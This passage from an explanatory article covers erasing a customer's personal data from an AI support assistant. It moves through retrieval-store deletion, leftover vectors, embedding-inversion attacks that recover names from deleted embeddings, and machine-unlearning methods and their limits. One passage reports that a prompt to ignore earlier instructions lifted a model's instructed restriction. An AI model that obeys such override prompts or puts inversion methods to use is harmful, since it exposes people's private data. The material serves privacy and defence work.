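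To meet CNIL's conditions for this, the provider must ensure that no user, even a malicious one, can reach the model directly or recover it through the system. The provider must always test the whole system with attacks, and contractual limits on access can't replace technical protection. If someone later finds a way to extract data, the provider must prevent further exploitation and consider whether it has suffered a data breach. If a breach puts people at risk, the provider must notify CNIL within 72 hours, and CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

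The argument works better for some companies than for others. The EDPB notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may make it harder to obtain data by questioning the model without making direct extraction harder. The broadband company's engineers have the fine-tuned model on their own server and can switch the filter off, so the company can still extract the data. If the company rented a model from a supplier and could only send it questions, the weights might contain personal data for the supplier but not for the company. That would fit the EDPB's July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation, which follow the EU Court's SRB ruling, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. The former customer would then have to send the erasure request to the supplier.

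A filter is most like an acceptable backup when it has an end date. If the company filters the former customer's details until it retrains the fine-tune next month, the customer has a short wait of known length, although the model stays in use in the meantime. The supplier of a base model that is very expensive to retrain may never set such a date. Its filter would then be like the open-ended promise that the ICO accepted in 2012.

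## Does deleting a document from a retrieval store remove the knowledge?

Even if the broadband company had never trained a model on the former customer's tickets, its assistant could still mention the customer, because it searches internal documents before it replies. One of these documents is a complaint report that names the customer. Another is an outdated fee policy, which could be why the assistant waives late fees.

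The company can find and delete both documents, which it can't do with anything in the model's weights. But the retrieval software has converted each document into several other forms, and the same information may also exist elsewhere.

### How the assistant finds a passage

The store holds the complaint report as a dozen passages. Neighbouring passages often overlap, so one sentence can appear in two of them. An embedding model represents each passage as a vector of several hundred numbers or more, and the software compares the question's vector $q$ with a passage's vector $p$, usually by cosine similarity:

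$$\cos(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\| \, \|p\|}$$

The result is close to 1 if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts are about the same thing.

Comparing a question with every passage takes too long in a large store, so vector databases use an index. The most common kind is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a network that links each entry to its closest neighbours. A search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the question, starting in a sparse upper layer and working down through denser ones to the bottom layer, which holds every entry. Searches for other documents may pass through the complaint report's entries, so removing those entries means repairing the links around them. Many databases put this off.

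### What a deletion has to reach

For a removal request $r$ at time $t$, Xu and colleagues define everything the operator has to deal with as

$$\mathrm{Cl}_t(r) = \mathrm{Seed}_t \cup \mathrm{Desc}_t \cup \mathrm{Restore}_t$$

$\mathrm{Seed}_t$ is every item that contains the information, $\mathrm{Desc}_t$ is everything derived from those items, and $\mathrm{Restore}_t$ is anything that could bring either back, such as an old snapshot. The formula doesn't help the company find these items, but it makes a useful checklist for the complaint report:

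| Where | What the company does | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | Deletes the file and its older versions | Looks for both in the shared folder |
| Passages | Deletes every passage cut from the report | Looks up each passage by its key |
| Embeddings and index entries | Deletes them and has the database rebuild that part of the index | Searches for the report's content, then inspects the index files |
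| Cached answers | Clears answers that drew on the report | Repeats old questions, also in other words |
| Logs | Deletes entries that quote the report | Searches the logs for its text and ID |
| Backups | Lets them expire and repeats the deletion after a restore | Restores one as a test |

Operators can easily overlook caches when deleting a document. Xu and colleagues give the example of an old address that passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a cached response. If the operator deletes only the record, the system still gives out the address.

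Identifiers make much of this work routine. In Azure AI Search, a Microsoft search service, every entry has a unique key, and a passage can also carry the ID of its parent document. After a deletion, looking up the key should produce a "not found" error. The company shouldn't rely on the reply to the deletion command, because the service also reports success for a key that never existed, such as a mistyped one.

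### Marked as deleted, still on disk

Vector databases often only mark an entry as deleted at first, as other databases do with tombstones. How long the marked entry stays depends on the product and its settings.

Azure AI Search removes marked entries within minutes. The Qdrant database instead uses a threshold, described on the *Optimizer* page of its documentation. Qdrant divides its entries into segments and, with the settings shown there, cleans up a segment only if it has at least 1,000 entries and more than 20% of them are marked as deleted. If the broadband company has 50,000 passages in one segment, the complaint report's dozen make up 0.024%, and the cleanup won't start until the company has deleted over 10,000. Qdrant may rebuild the segment sooner for another reason, which also removes marked entries, but there is no guaranteed date. The company can lower the threshold if it accepts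 more frequent rebuilds.

The Weaviate database starts a cleanup every five minutes by default, according to Weaviate's *Vector index*. Operators can set a minimum and maximum number of entries per cleanup. For a cluster with 300 million objects in each part of the index, Weaviate suggests starting with a minimum of one million and a maximum of ten million. With that minimum, a dozen deleted entries from a single customer would presumably not be cleaned up until many other entries had been deleted.

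In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested whether entries marked as deleted can be recovered. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into the ChromaDB database and deleted 500 with the normal command. ChromaDB returned none of the 500, but the researchers read its index file directly and extracted all of them, almost identical to the originals. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function, so an application built on it can only hide entries. Their evidence on Weaviate is much weaker because they couldn't read its files. They inferred that the vectors remained because disk use grew after the deletion, but the deletion marks might explain that growth.

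An attacker needs the index files for this, so a customer chatting with the assistant can't do it. The danger comes mainly from insiders, misconfigured storage and stolen backups.

### What someone can read from an embedding

Leftover vectors can still reveal a deleted document because they can be turned back into text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) traces how this became possible. Song and Raghunathan first recovered the words of a text without their order, and later researchers generated whole sentences. Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, generates a candidate text, then repeatedly embeds it, compares the result with the target vector and revises the text.

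Chakraborttii and colleagues ran Vec2Text on the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people and recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. To check whether some of these were lucky guesses or came from similar undeleted records, they took 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and still recovered names or places from nine. Vec2Text recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes or from OpenAI embeddings.

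The OpenAI result probably reflects a mismatched tool. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on 800 texts in each of five categories. They recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capitals and spaces. These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, much shorter than a typical passage. Exact recovery of the complaint report would therefore be harder, but an attacker may need only a name and one embarrassing detail.

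Attackers also need less preparation than before. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, a 2025 method that works with a small number of leaked vectors, and Zero2Text, a 2026 method that needs no leaked pairs of texts and vectors. A Zero2Text attacker only needs to be able to send texts to the same embedding model, and anyone can pay to use a commercial one. Compressing the vectors gives little protection. In the *Ghost Vectors* tests, storing each number in eight bits kept 93% of the reconstruction quality, and storing it in a single bit kept 59%.

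The embeddings of the complaint report are derived data that can reveal whom it is about, so the company has to delete them along with the text. Old backups are also a risk, because an attacker who obtains a copied index file has the same vectors.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose crypto-shredding as a remedy. Their version encrypts a user's vectors on deletion and then destroys the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and left nothing recoverable in the live index, but copies made before the encryption remain readable. NIST's draft guideline avoids this problem by requiring encryption before the data are first stored. Chakraborttii and colleagues also warn that deleting a key from an ordinary SQLite database can leave the key in unused parts of the file.

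### How a deleted fact comes back

The assistant may still state a fact after it has been completely deleted from the store, because the model may also have learned it in training. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with SBU, a method that removes medical information from both a model and its store of 2,000 entries. After the deletion of 100 items, searches returned none of them, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. The broadband company can check whether a fact comes from the store or the model by asking about the former customer with retrieval switched off. If the assistant still mentions the divorce, the company has to address the fine-tuned model too.

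After a document is deleted, another document may still state or imply the same fact. For example, if a weekly report mentions that an engineer's visit to 12 Mill Lane was postponed because of a family court hearing, a model could use that to guess the deleted fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives a real example, although it involves facts removed from a model's weights. Researchers suppressed the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Another language model could still infer it because two related facts remained, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns the building.

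Xu and colleagues include such related facts in a removal only if the request covers them. An erasure request covers personal data about the customer wherever it appears, so the company should look for the weekly report too. The retrieval store can help, because searching by meaning can find "the man at number 12", which a search by account number would miss. But it ranks passages by similarity, so it can't guarantee a complete list.

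The third route is synchronisation. Many stores have an indexer, a program that regularly copies new and changed files from a shared folder. If staff delete the passages but leave the file, a later run may import it again. If they delete the file first, its entries can stay in the index because the indexer doesn't track deleted files, according to Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*. Microsoft recommends marking the file as deleted, letting the indexer remove its entries, and only then deleting the file. This works only if the operator sets it up before the first run. Otherwise, entries for files deleted earlier remain even after a reset, and Microsoft suggests building a new index. The method also doesn't work where one file produces many entries, so the operator has to delete those directly.

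Deleting a document does not always remove its content from a system's answers. In a 2024 question on Microsoft's support forum, *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data*, a user called lakshmi reported deleting a file, resetting and rerunning the indexer, and still getting answers from the deleted document.

A colleague may also upload an old copy from an email. The company can check new files against its deletion log, but a hash of the complaint report matches only an identical file, so a version with one changed line would get through.

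### Comparing the store with a fresh one

The company can test a deletion more strictly by building a second store without the complaint report and comparing the two. If $G(D)$ is the store built from a set of documents $D$, deleting the documents $B$ is exact when

$$\mathrm{delete}\big(G(A \cup B),\, B\big) = G(A)$$

where $A$ is the documents that remain. Allu (2026), in *Lightfoot*, applied this test to graph stores, in which a language model also extracts names and facts from the passages and links them. Of 17 open-source frameworks that Allu reviewed, only five could delete a document, and none documented or tested whether the result matched a store that had never contained it.

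Allu deleted 1,140 of 11,402 passages from each of three retrieval systems. Of the deleted passages, 229 contained evidence for the test questions, and no system retrieved any of them afterwards. Deletion took 14 seconds in Allu's own system, Lightfoot, and nine seconds in HippoRAG 2. LightRAG took 3.7 hours and 2,187 calls to a language model, because it merges what different documents say about a person or thing into one description and had to rewrite every description that a deleted document had contributed to.

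Lightfoot avoids merged descriptions, and after the deletion its store was identical to a fresh one. HippoRAG 2 also matched, apart from rounding errors, but failed a second test that Allu designed to resemble a customer database. In that test, 160 passages each named one account and one order, and Allu deleted every fourth passage. HippoRAG 2 then had 7,558 links between similar names, while a fresh build had 8,123, because HippoRAG 2 links each name to at most 100 others and didn't fill the places freed by the deletion. The missing links don't expose anyone's data, so this matters more for search quality than for erasure. A gap in Lightfoot matters more for erasure, because its deletion clears most caches but not the one kept by an optional component that compares names.

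In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) claim that a deleted record still influences a store. In 270 trials on five systems, no deleted entry appeared among the top 40 results. They also measured how far the average position of the top five results moved after a deletion. In ChromaDB, it moved by a median of 0.152 when they deleted the top result and by 0.041 when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. With five queries, they could detect the deletion 61.1% of the time.

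The researchers' conclusion goes too far. Removing the top result always changes the top five, because the sixth moves up. The figure was still 0.152 when they rebuilt the whole index from scratch without the record, so they were mostly measuring the record's absence. A narrower risk remains, because someone who can query the store before and after a deletion may notice that something is gone and might guess that a customer asked for erasure.

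Erasure standards fit the retrieval store better than any other part of the assistant. Each passage has a key, just as a ticket does in an ordinary database, so the company can delete it and confirm that the passage is gone. If the company doesn't trust its database's delete command, it can build a new index. In Allu's tests, indexing all 11,402 passages cost between $1.64 and about $9.50 in model calls, depending on the system. Retraining a large base model costs far more. The standards fit less well when a store merges many documents into one summary, because the company has to identify every summary that used the complaint report and have a model rewrite it.

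### Hiding a topic

Some researchers use retrieval to hide information without deleting it. Xu and colleagues describe methods that retrieve instructions or other text to steer the model's answer without changing its weights. *C²U in RAG* (2026) changes the search instead. In one test with questions about fictional authors, the goal is to suppress passages about one topic, such as an author's family, while still retrieving the author's other passages.

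Blocking an assistant from using information on a topic is suppression, because the documents and weights remain. It can still help when a company has to keep a document for a legal claim but doesn't want the assistant to use it, though moving the document out of the store would usually be simpler and more reliable. Topic-level suppression makes more sense when one passage mixes information the assistant needs with information it shouldn't use, and nobody can easily edit the passage.

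### When a document causes the habit

Suppose the old fee policy allows staff to waive a first late fee, and the assistant retrieves it whenever a customer complains about a late fee. The company can test whether the policy causes the assistant to waive fees by replaying the same 200 complaints with and without it, clearing the cache each time. If the number of waivers falls from 70 to 3 without the policy, the policy explains nearly all of them. If it falls only to 64, something else can produce the waivers, most likely the fine-tune. The policy might still contribute, because either cause alone may be enough for the assistant to waive a fee. The company should remove the policy anyway, and repeat the test after correcting the fine-tune.

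Deleting the policy also leaves the assistant with no rule to retrieve, so it might fall back on what it learned from the old tickets. The company needs to replace the old policy with a current one saying that only supervisors may waive fees. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that an old summary can override newer evidence because a search ranks it higher. The company also needs to remove training slides that quote the old rule and any of the assistant's replies saved in the store as examples.

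Marking the fee policy's entries as deleted is enough if searches reliably skip them. Nobody has a right to have the policy erased, and the company may want to keep an archived copy to explain past waivers. Marking the entries is not enough for the complaint report, because someone can still recover the former customer's name from its hidden vectors.

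## Can what a fine-tune taught be taken out again?

If the fine-tune has memorised the former customer's divorce, the company has to change or replace the fine-tune. How hard this is depends on how the company trained it and what the company has done with it since.

### Deleting an adapter

A common way to fine-tune a language model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produces an adapter. As Lizzo and Heck (2026) explain in *Unlearning in LLMs*, LoRA freezes the base model's weights and trains two small matrices next to a large one. For an input $x$, that part of the model then computes

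$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen matrix from the base model, and $B$ and $A$ are the trained ones. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical small setting, $A$ and $B$ together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

Everything the model learned from the tickets is in these small matrices. If the company deletes them, the model computes $W_0 x$ again, as it did before the fine-tuning. Nobody needs to test $W_0$ for traces of the tickets, because the fine-tuning never changed it.

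Deleting the adapter works only if the company still runs it separately. Companies sometimes add $BA$ to $W_0$ and store the sum, which saves a little computation on every reply. The merged model has no adapter to delete, so the company needs an untouched copy of the base model. Deleting the adapter also doesn't change anything the company has already built from it, such as a smaller model trained on the assistant's answers.

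Deleting the adapter also removes what the assistant learned from all 400,000 tickets, although the former customer wrote perhaps a dozen of them. The company would therefore train a new adapter on the remaining tickets, starting from the base model. That is probably the best solution for a fine-tune of this size, and it is the remedy CNIL prefers. Other methods become attractive when requests are frequent, the fine-tune is very large, or the data are in the base model.

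Adapters can also be trained to suppress unwanted content. *BLADE* (2026) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) both describe methods that do this without changing the original weights. *BLADE* lists it as a benefit that disabling the adapter restores the original model. For an erasure request this is a drawback, because anyone with access to the files can switch the adapter off, as they could an output filter.

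### Exact and approximate unlearning

Retraining without the data is the standard against which researchers measure other methods. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the *forget set* that has to go, and $R = D \setminus F$ the *retain set* that may stay. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ is a model trained only on $R$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over the models that could result. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. The software shuffles the tickets and may start from random values, so two runs on the same tickets produce different weights. The unlearned model doesn't have to match any particular retrained model, but every possible model has to be as likely to result from unlearning as from retraining.

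Approximate unlearning allows a limited difference. One common version requires that, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. $S$ could be all the models that complete "the customer at 12 Mill Lane is" with "going through a divorce". The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much more likely, in proportion, one procedure is than the other to produce a model in $S$, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance. Suppose 2% of retrained models would complete the sentence this way. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, at most about 2.3% of unlearned models may do so. If both numbers are zero, the unlearning is exact.

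Nobody can confirm either property by inspecting one finished model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that training on different data can lead to the same weights. Their evidence that the data are gone is therefore the procedure that produced the model, so a controller relying on exact unlearning would have to document how it trained the model.

Even exact unlearning removes only the influence of the forget set. As Yoon and colleagues note, a retrained model can still give the same answer if the information also appears in the remaining data. If a neighbour's ticket mentions the divorce, the company has to add that remark to the forget set.

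### Training in pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues developed a way to make exact unlearning cheaper by preparing for it during training. They called it SISA, for *sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated*. With the broadband company's 400,000 tickets, it could work as follows:

1. The company divides the tickets into 20 shards of 20,000, with each ticket in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing during training.
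3. It divides each shard into 50 slices of 400 tickets. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment. Then it adds the second slice, continues training, saves another checkpoint, and so on.
4. When a question arrives, all 20 models process it, and software combines their predictions by voting or averaging.

If the company has to remove a ticket from slice 30 of shard 7, it deletes the ticket, loads the checkpoint it saved after slice 29 and repeats the training from there. The other 19 models were not trained on the ticket. The company also has to delete the old checkpoints from slice 30 onwards, because the ticket influenced all of them.

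A single deletion therefore affects only a twentieth of the tickets. The slices reduce the work further, to an average of $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3n}$ of what retraining the whole shard would take, where $n$ is the number of slices. With 50 slices, the company does about as much work as training on 13,500 tickets instead of 20,000.

The company could also collect several requests and process them together. If $K$ deletions fall at random among $S$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

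$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K\right)$$

The term $(1 - 1/S)^K$ is the probability that all $K$ deletions miss a given shard. With 20 shards and 10 deletions, the company would expect to retrain $20(1 - 0.95^{10})$, or about 8 shards. With 60 deletions, it would expect to retrain about 19, which is almost all of them. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the method saves time only below about three requests per shard.

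Many companies would stay well below that limit, but they can lose this advantage if they spread each customer's tickets across shards at random. If the former customer has ten tickets scattered this way, this one request affects about eight shards. The company can avoid this by keeping all of a customer's tickets in the same shard, as Bourtoule and colleagues assume in their calculations.

More shards make deletion faster but leave each model with less training data. In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled eight requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection with 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the correct category was among the model's top five predictions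 19.45 percentage points less often. The loss was much smaller when the researchers started with a model already trained on public images and divided only the data for its further training. With ten shards, its top prediction was correct about four percentage points less often. The support assistant is more like this case because the company also starts with a finished base model.

All these tests used classifiers, whose outputs are easy to combine by vote. Running 20 language models for every reply would be expensive. Lizzo and Heck consider SISA rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training process and much more storage. SISA also can't help with a model already trained in one piece.

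Adapters make the idea more practical. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a method called S³T, which trains the adapter for one layer of the model on the first slice and then freezes it. It trains the next layer's adapter on the first two slices, and so on. To delete something from the third slice, the operator switches off every adapter layer trained on that slice and keeps the earlier ones. The model may get worse, but the unlearning is exact and needs no immediate retraining. Since a deletion from the first slice would disable every adapter layer, the method also trains versions with the slices in different orders.

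Both methods depend on a lineage record that gives the shard and slice of every ticket. The company has to create this record before training.

### Changing finished weights

If retraining costs too much and nobody prepared for deletion, an operator can try to change the finished weights. The usual approximate methods do this by reversing ordinary training.

The cross-entropy loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token during training. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

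*Gradient ascent* adjusts the model's weights to increase the loss on the forget set. It is hard to know when to stop, because the loss has no upper limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the weights keep changing quickly even after the unwanted answer has become very unlikely, until the model produces gibberish. They call this *catastrophic collapse*.

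*Gradient difference* adds a second term to protect everything else. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -L_{\text{CE}}(D_f; \theta) + L_{\text{CE}}(D_r; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the average cross-entropy loss, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. The first term makes the model worse at reproducing the former customer's tickets, and the second keeps it good at answering from the others. The first term still has no limit, though, so an operator that runs the method for too long can damage the model.

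*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) deals with this by making the method lose force as it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

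Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the changed model gives the unwanted answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the original model. $\mathbb{E}_{D_f}$ is the average over the forget set. The ratio of the two probabilities starts at 1 and falls as the changed model becomes less likely to give that answer.

The number $\beta$ determines how soon the method eases off. If $\rho$ is the ratio, NPO changes the weights as gradient ascent would, but multiplies each example's contribution by

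$$w = \frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{\rho^{\beta} + 1}$$

Lin and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$. At that value, $w$ falls from 1 to about 0.02 once each token of a 40-token answer is about a third as likely as before. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent again.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a 2024 benchmark with questions about 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term came statistically close to a retrained model while keeping most of the model's other abilities. This was a clear improvement on gradient ascent. Researchers have since examined more closely what remains in the weights.

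### Removed or only hidden?

Lin and colleagues tested unlearning on two open models with eight billion parameters, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained both on all 200 TOFU authors and then tried to remove ten. Besides gradient difference and NPO, they tested KL minimization, which replaces gradient difference's second term with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

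| Model and method | Ten authors to forget | 190 authors to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 |
| KL minimization | 47.9 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 27.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before unlearning | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Gradient difference | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| KL minimization | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| NPO | 21.9 | 24.7 |

On both models, the method that lowered the first column most also lowered the second most. KL minimization barely changed Llama's scores but more than halved both of Qwen's, so an operator can't assume that a method that worked on another model will work on its own. The results include no score for a model that never saw the ten authors. Such a model's answers would still share some words with the correct ones, so without its score it is hard to say how far the first column should fall.

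Other abilities may suffer as well. When Lin and colleagues gave the Llama models a search tool, the NPO version used it for 48.5% of questions about authors whose details it was supposed to retain, while the other two versions used it for over 97%. They did not test the original model with the tool, so these figures compare only the three methods.

The unlearned models usually made something up instead of declining to answer. One question was how the early life of Raven Marais, an invented author, had shaped the author's style. The correct answer mentions a lawyer father and a zoologist mother. After NPO, Qwen instead described a childhood in a mixture of urban and rural environments.

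A fabricated answer doesn't show that the method failed, because a model that had never seen the data might guess too. Zhang and colleagues count fluent wrong answers as an advantage over gibberish. But the writers described in TOFU are fictional. If the support assistant stops mentioning the divorce and invents another reason for the former customer's cancelled appointment, the company has replaced a true statement about a real person with a false one.

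**Further training.** A model can also give all the right answers and still retain what it was supposed to lose. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical, so any test based on outputs would have suggested that the first model had lost its Korean.

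Next, the researchers trained both models on Korean text. The imitator learned Korean much faster than the oracle did, so something useful had survived in its weights. A model trained from scratch to imitate the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The researchers got the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction.

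This is strong evidence that matching a retrained model's answers isn't enough, because no practical method is likely to match them as closely as these models did. But the models were small, and the researchers trained them again on the same kind of material they had removed, whereas someone who already has the former customer's tickets doesn't need to extract them from a model.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that further training on harmless data tends to bring forgotten content back, even when the data contains none of that content, and it attributes this to syntax. The company's new tickets presumably have much the same syntax as its old ones. If the company unlearns the former customer's data in March and updates the fine-tune with new tickets in June, the update might undo the unlearning without anyone attacking the model. A customer who can only chat with the assistant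 can't retrain it, so this risk comes mainly from the company and anyone else who has the weights.

**Compression.** Operators often store weights less precisely to save memory, for example in four bits instead of 16. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why this can reverse unlearning. The usual unlearning methods spread tiny changes over billions of weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical change was around 0.000001, but the smallest rounding step was about 0.00084. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before the unlearning.

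Sadhu and colleagues tested the effect of compression on unlearning with WMDP's biology questions. Models that had unlearned through gradient ascent regained some accuracy after compression. The paper reports the gain as up to five percentage points in one place and six to seven in another. The methods that withstood compression had mostly achieved little to begin with, lowering accuracy on the forget set by an average of 1.6 points. Research presented at ICLR 2025 had reported much larger effects, with compression restoring up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge.

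Newer methods seem to have largely solved this particular problem:

- The method of Sadhu and colleagues finds the parts of the model that contribute most to the unwanted answers, changes only those, and enlarges each change until it exceeds the rounding step. Compression then lowered accuracy on the forget set by another four points.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that its method withstands 4-bit compression after altering only about 0.1% of the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term lost most of their usefulness in the same test.
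- The method in *KUDA* (2026) also kept its effect at eight and four bits, although the 4-bit models were somewhat less capable in general.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that memorisation stayed low after compression on both the news and the book texts in MUSE, an older benchmark.

Surviving compression is still weak evidence of removal. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that is particularly resistant to compression because it leaves the weights unchanged and instead redirects the model's internal calculations while the model is answering. In one comparison, it kept a usefulness score of 69.6, close to the retrained model's 74.5, while competing methods fell to 52.7 or lower. The method could be an excellent way to keep a topic out of a product, but it leaves the original model intact.

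### Passing on only the good part

The Korean experiment also suggests a remedy, since the imitator that started untrained never acquired what the oracle lacked. Training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher) is called *distillation*. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model, then distilled it into a student with random starting weights. The student learned the wanted abilities from the teacher's outputs but relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the teacher did. In some tests it was almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

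Training a student from nothing is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the weights after ordinary unlearning, $N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ here sets the strength of the noise. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves the model as it is, to 1, which replaces all its weights with noise. The undamaged model then acts as the teacher until the damaged one works well again. A higher $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair longer.

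At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much compute. It required labeling only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted. UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a ready-made Google model. It made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% as much as Google used to train it.

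*DUET* (2026) uses distillation in another way. It trains a student model to behave, without any instruction, like a teacher model that has been instructed not to reveal facts about Harry Potter. On questions about the books, a prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised the teacher's score from 4.52 to 37.62, nearly the score of an unrestricted model, but raised the student's only from 5.98 to 7.27. This shows that trained weights resist such prompts better than an instruction does. The test didn't check whether further training would bring the facts back, so it doesn't show that they are gone.

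The broadband company would have little reason to use distillation, because training a new adapter takes less than 60% of the compute needed to retrain a whole model and gives an exact result. Distillation is more promising for the supplier of a base model, particularly one that already makes smaller versions of its models this way. A supplier acting on an erasure request would also have to leave the person's data out of the text it uses for distillation, or it would be processing that data again.

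### Is "unlearning" the right word?

Researchers call nearly all of these methods "unlearning", which Yoon and colleagues think is misleading. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, judged against a model retrained without that data. By their standard, gradient difference and NPO are forms of suppression, because they make certain outputs less likely without guaranteeing anything about the rest of the model.

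One of their examples is a model trained without permission on mathematical solutions that another company's model had written. The training makes it better at mathematics in general. If the developer then has to make the model unlearn the solutions, it could make the model fail on those problems, which would pass a typical unlearning test, while keeping the general improvement. A model retrained without the solutions might not have that improvement. The developer would be keeping a benefit that the FTC's orders are supposed to take away.

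The researchers trace part of the confusion to benchmarks. TOFU's main score compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later papers dropped the comparison and counted wrong answers as success, so a model that refuses everything scores very well on their tests.

Many developers only need to keep certain content away from users and may see no reason to care how the model does it. Yoon and colleagues accept this as a legitimate goal but want developers to call it something other than "unlearning". Another objection is that nobody can retrain the largest models just for comparison. The researchers answer that a developer can use a substitute, such as the last checkpoint before the disputed data entered training, as long as it discloses the substitution. They would also accept "unlearning" as a general term if each paper stated what it guarantees.

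Their definition suits the former customer's request, which concerns specific tickets. It doesn't settle what the law requires, because a model could pass the EDPB's extraction test without resembling a retrained one. But the company can compress its own model or train it further with ordinary tools, and if either step brings back the former customer's details, the company can hardly argue that extraction is unlikely.

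### Merged models and students

By the time a request arrives, the company may have made other models from the fine-tune by merging it with another fine-tune, compressing it for a cheaper server, or using its answers to train a smaller assistant.

Merging is usually simple arithmetic. Lizzo and Heck describe *task vectors*, which are the differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's. If the company combined its support and sales assistants, it might have computed

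$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + 0.6\,\tau_{\text{support}} + 0.4\,\tau_{\text{sales}}$$

where each $\tau$ is a task vector. To erase the former customer's data, the company retrains the support fine-tune without the tickets and repeats the sum. For this it needs the base model, the sales vector and the two proportions.

If someone trained the merged model further, subtracting the old support vector no longer removes all of the old tickets' influence. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that each training update depends on all the earlier ones, so the old tickets also affected what the model learned later. The company would have to repeat the later training on the corrected model.

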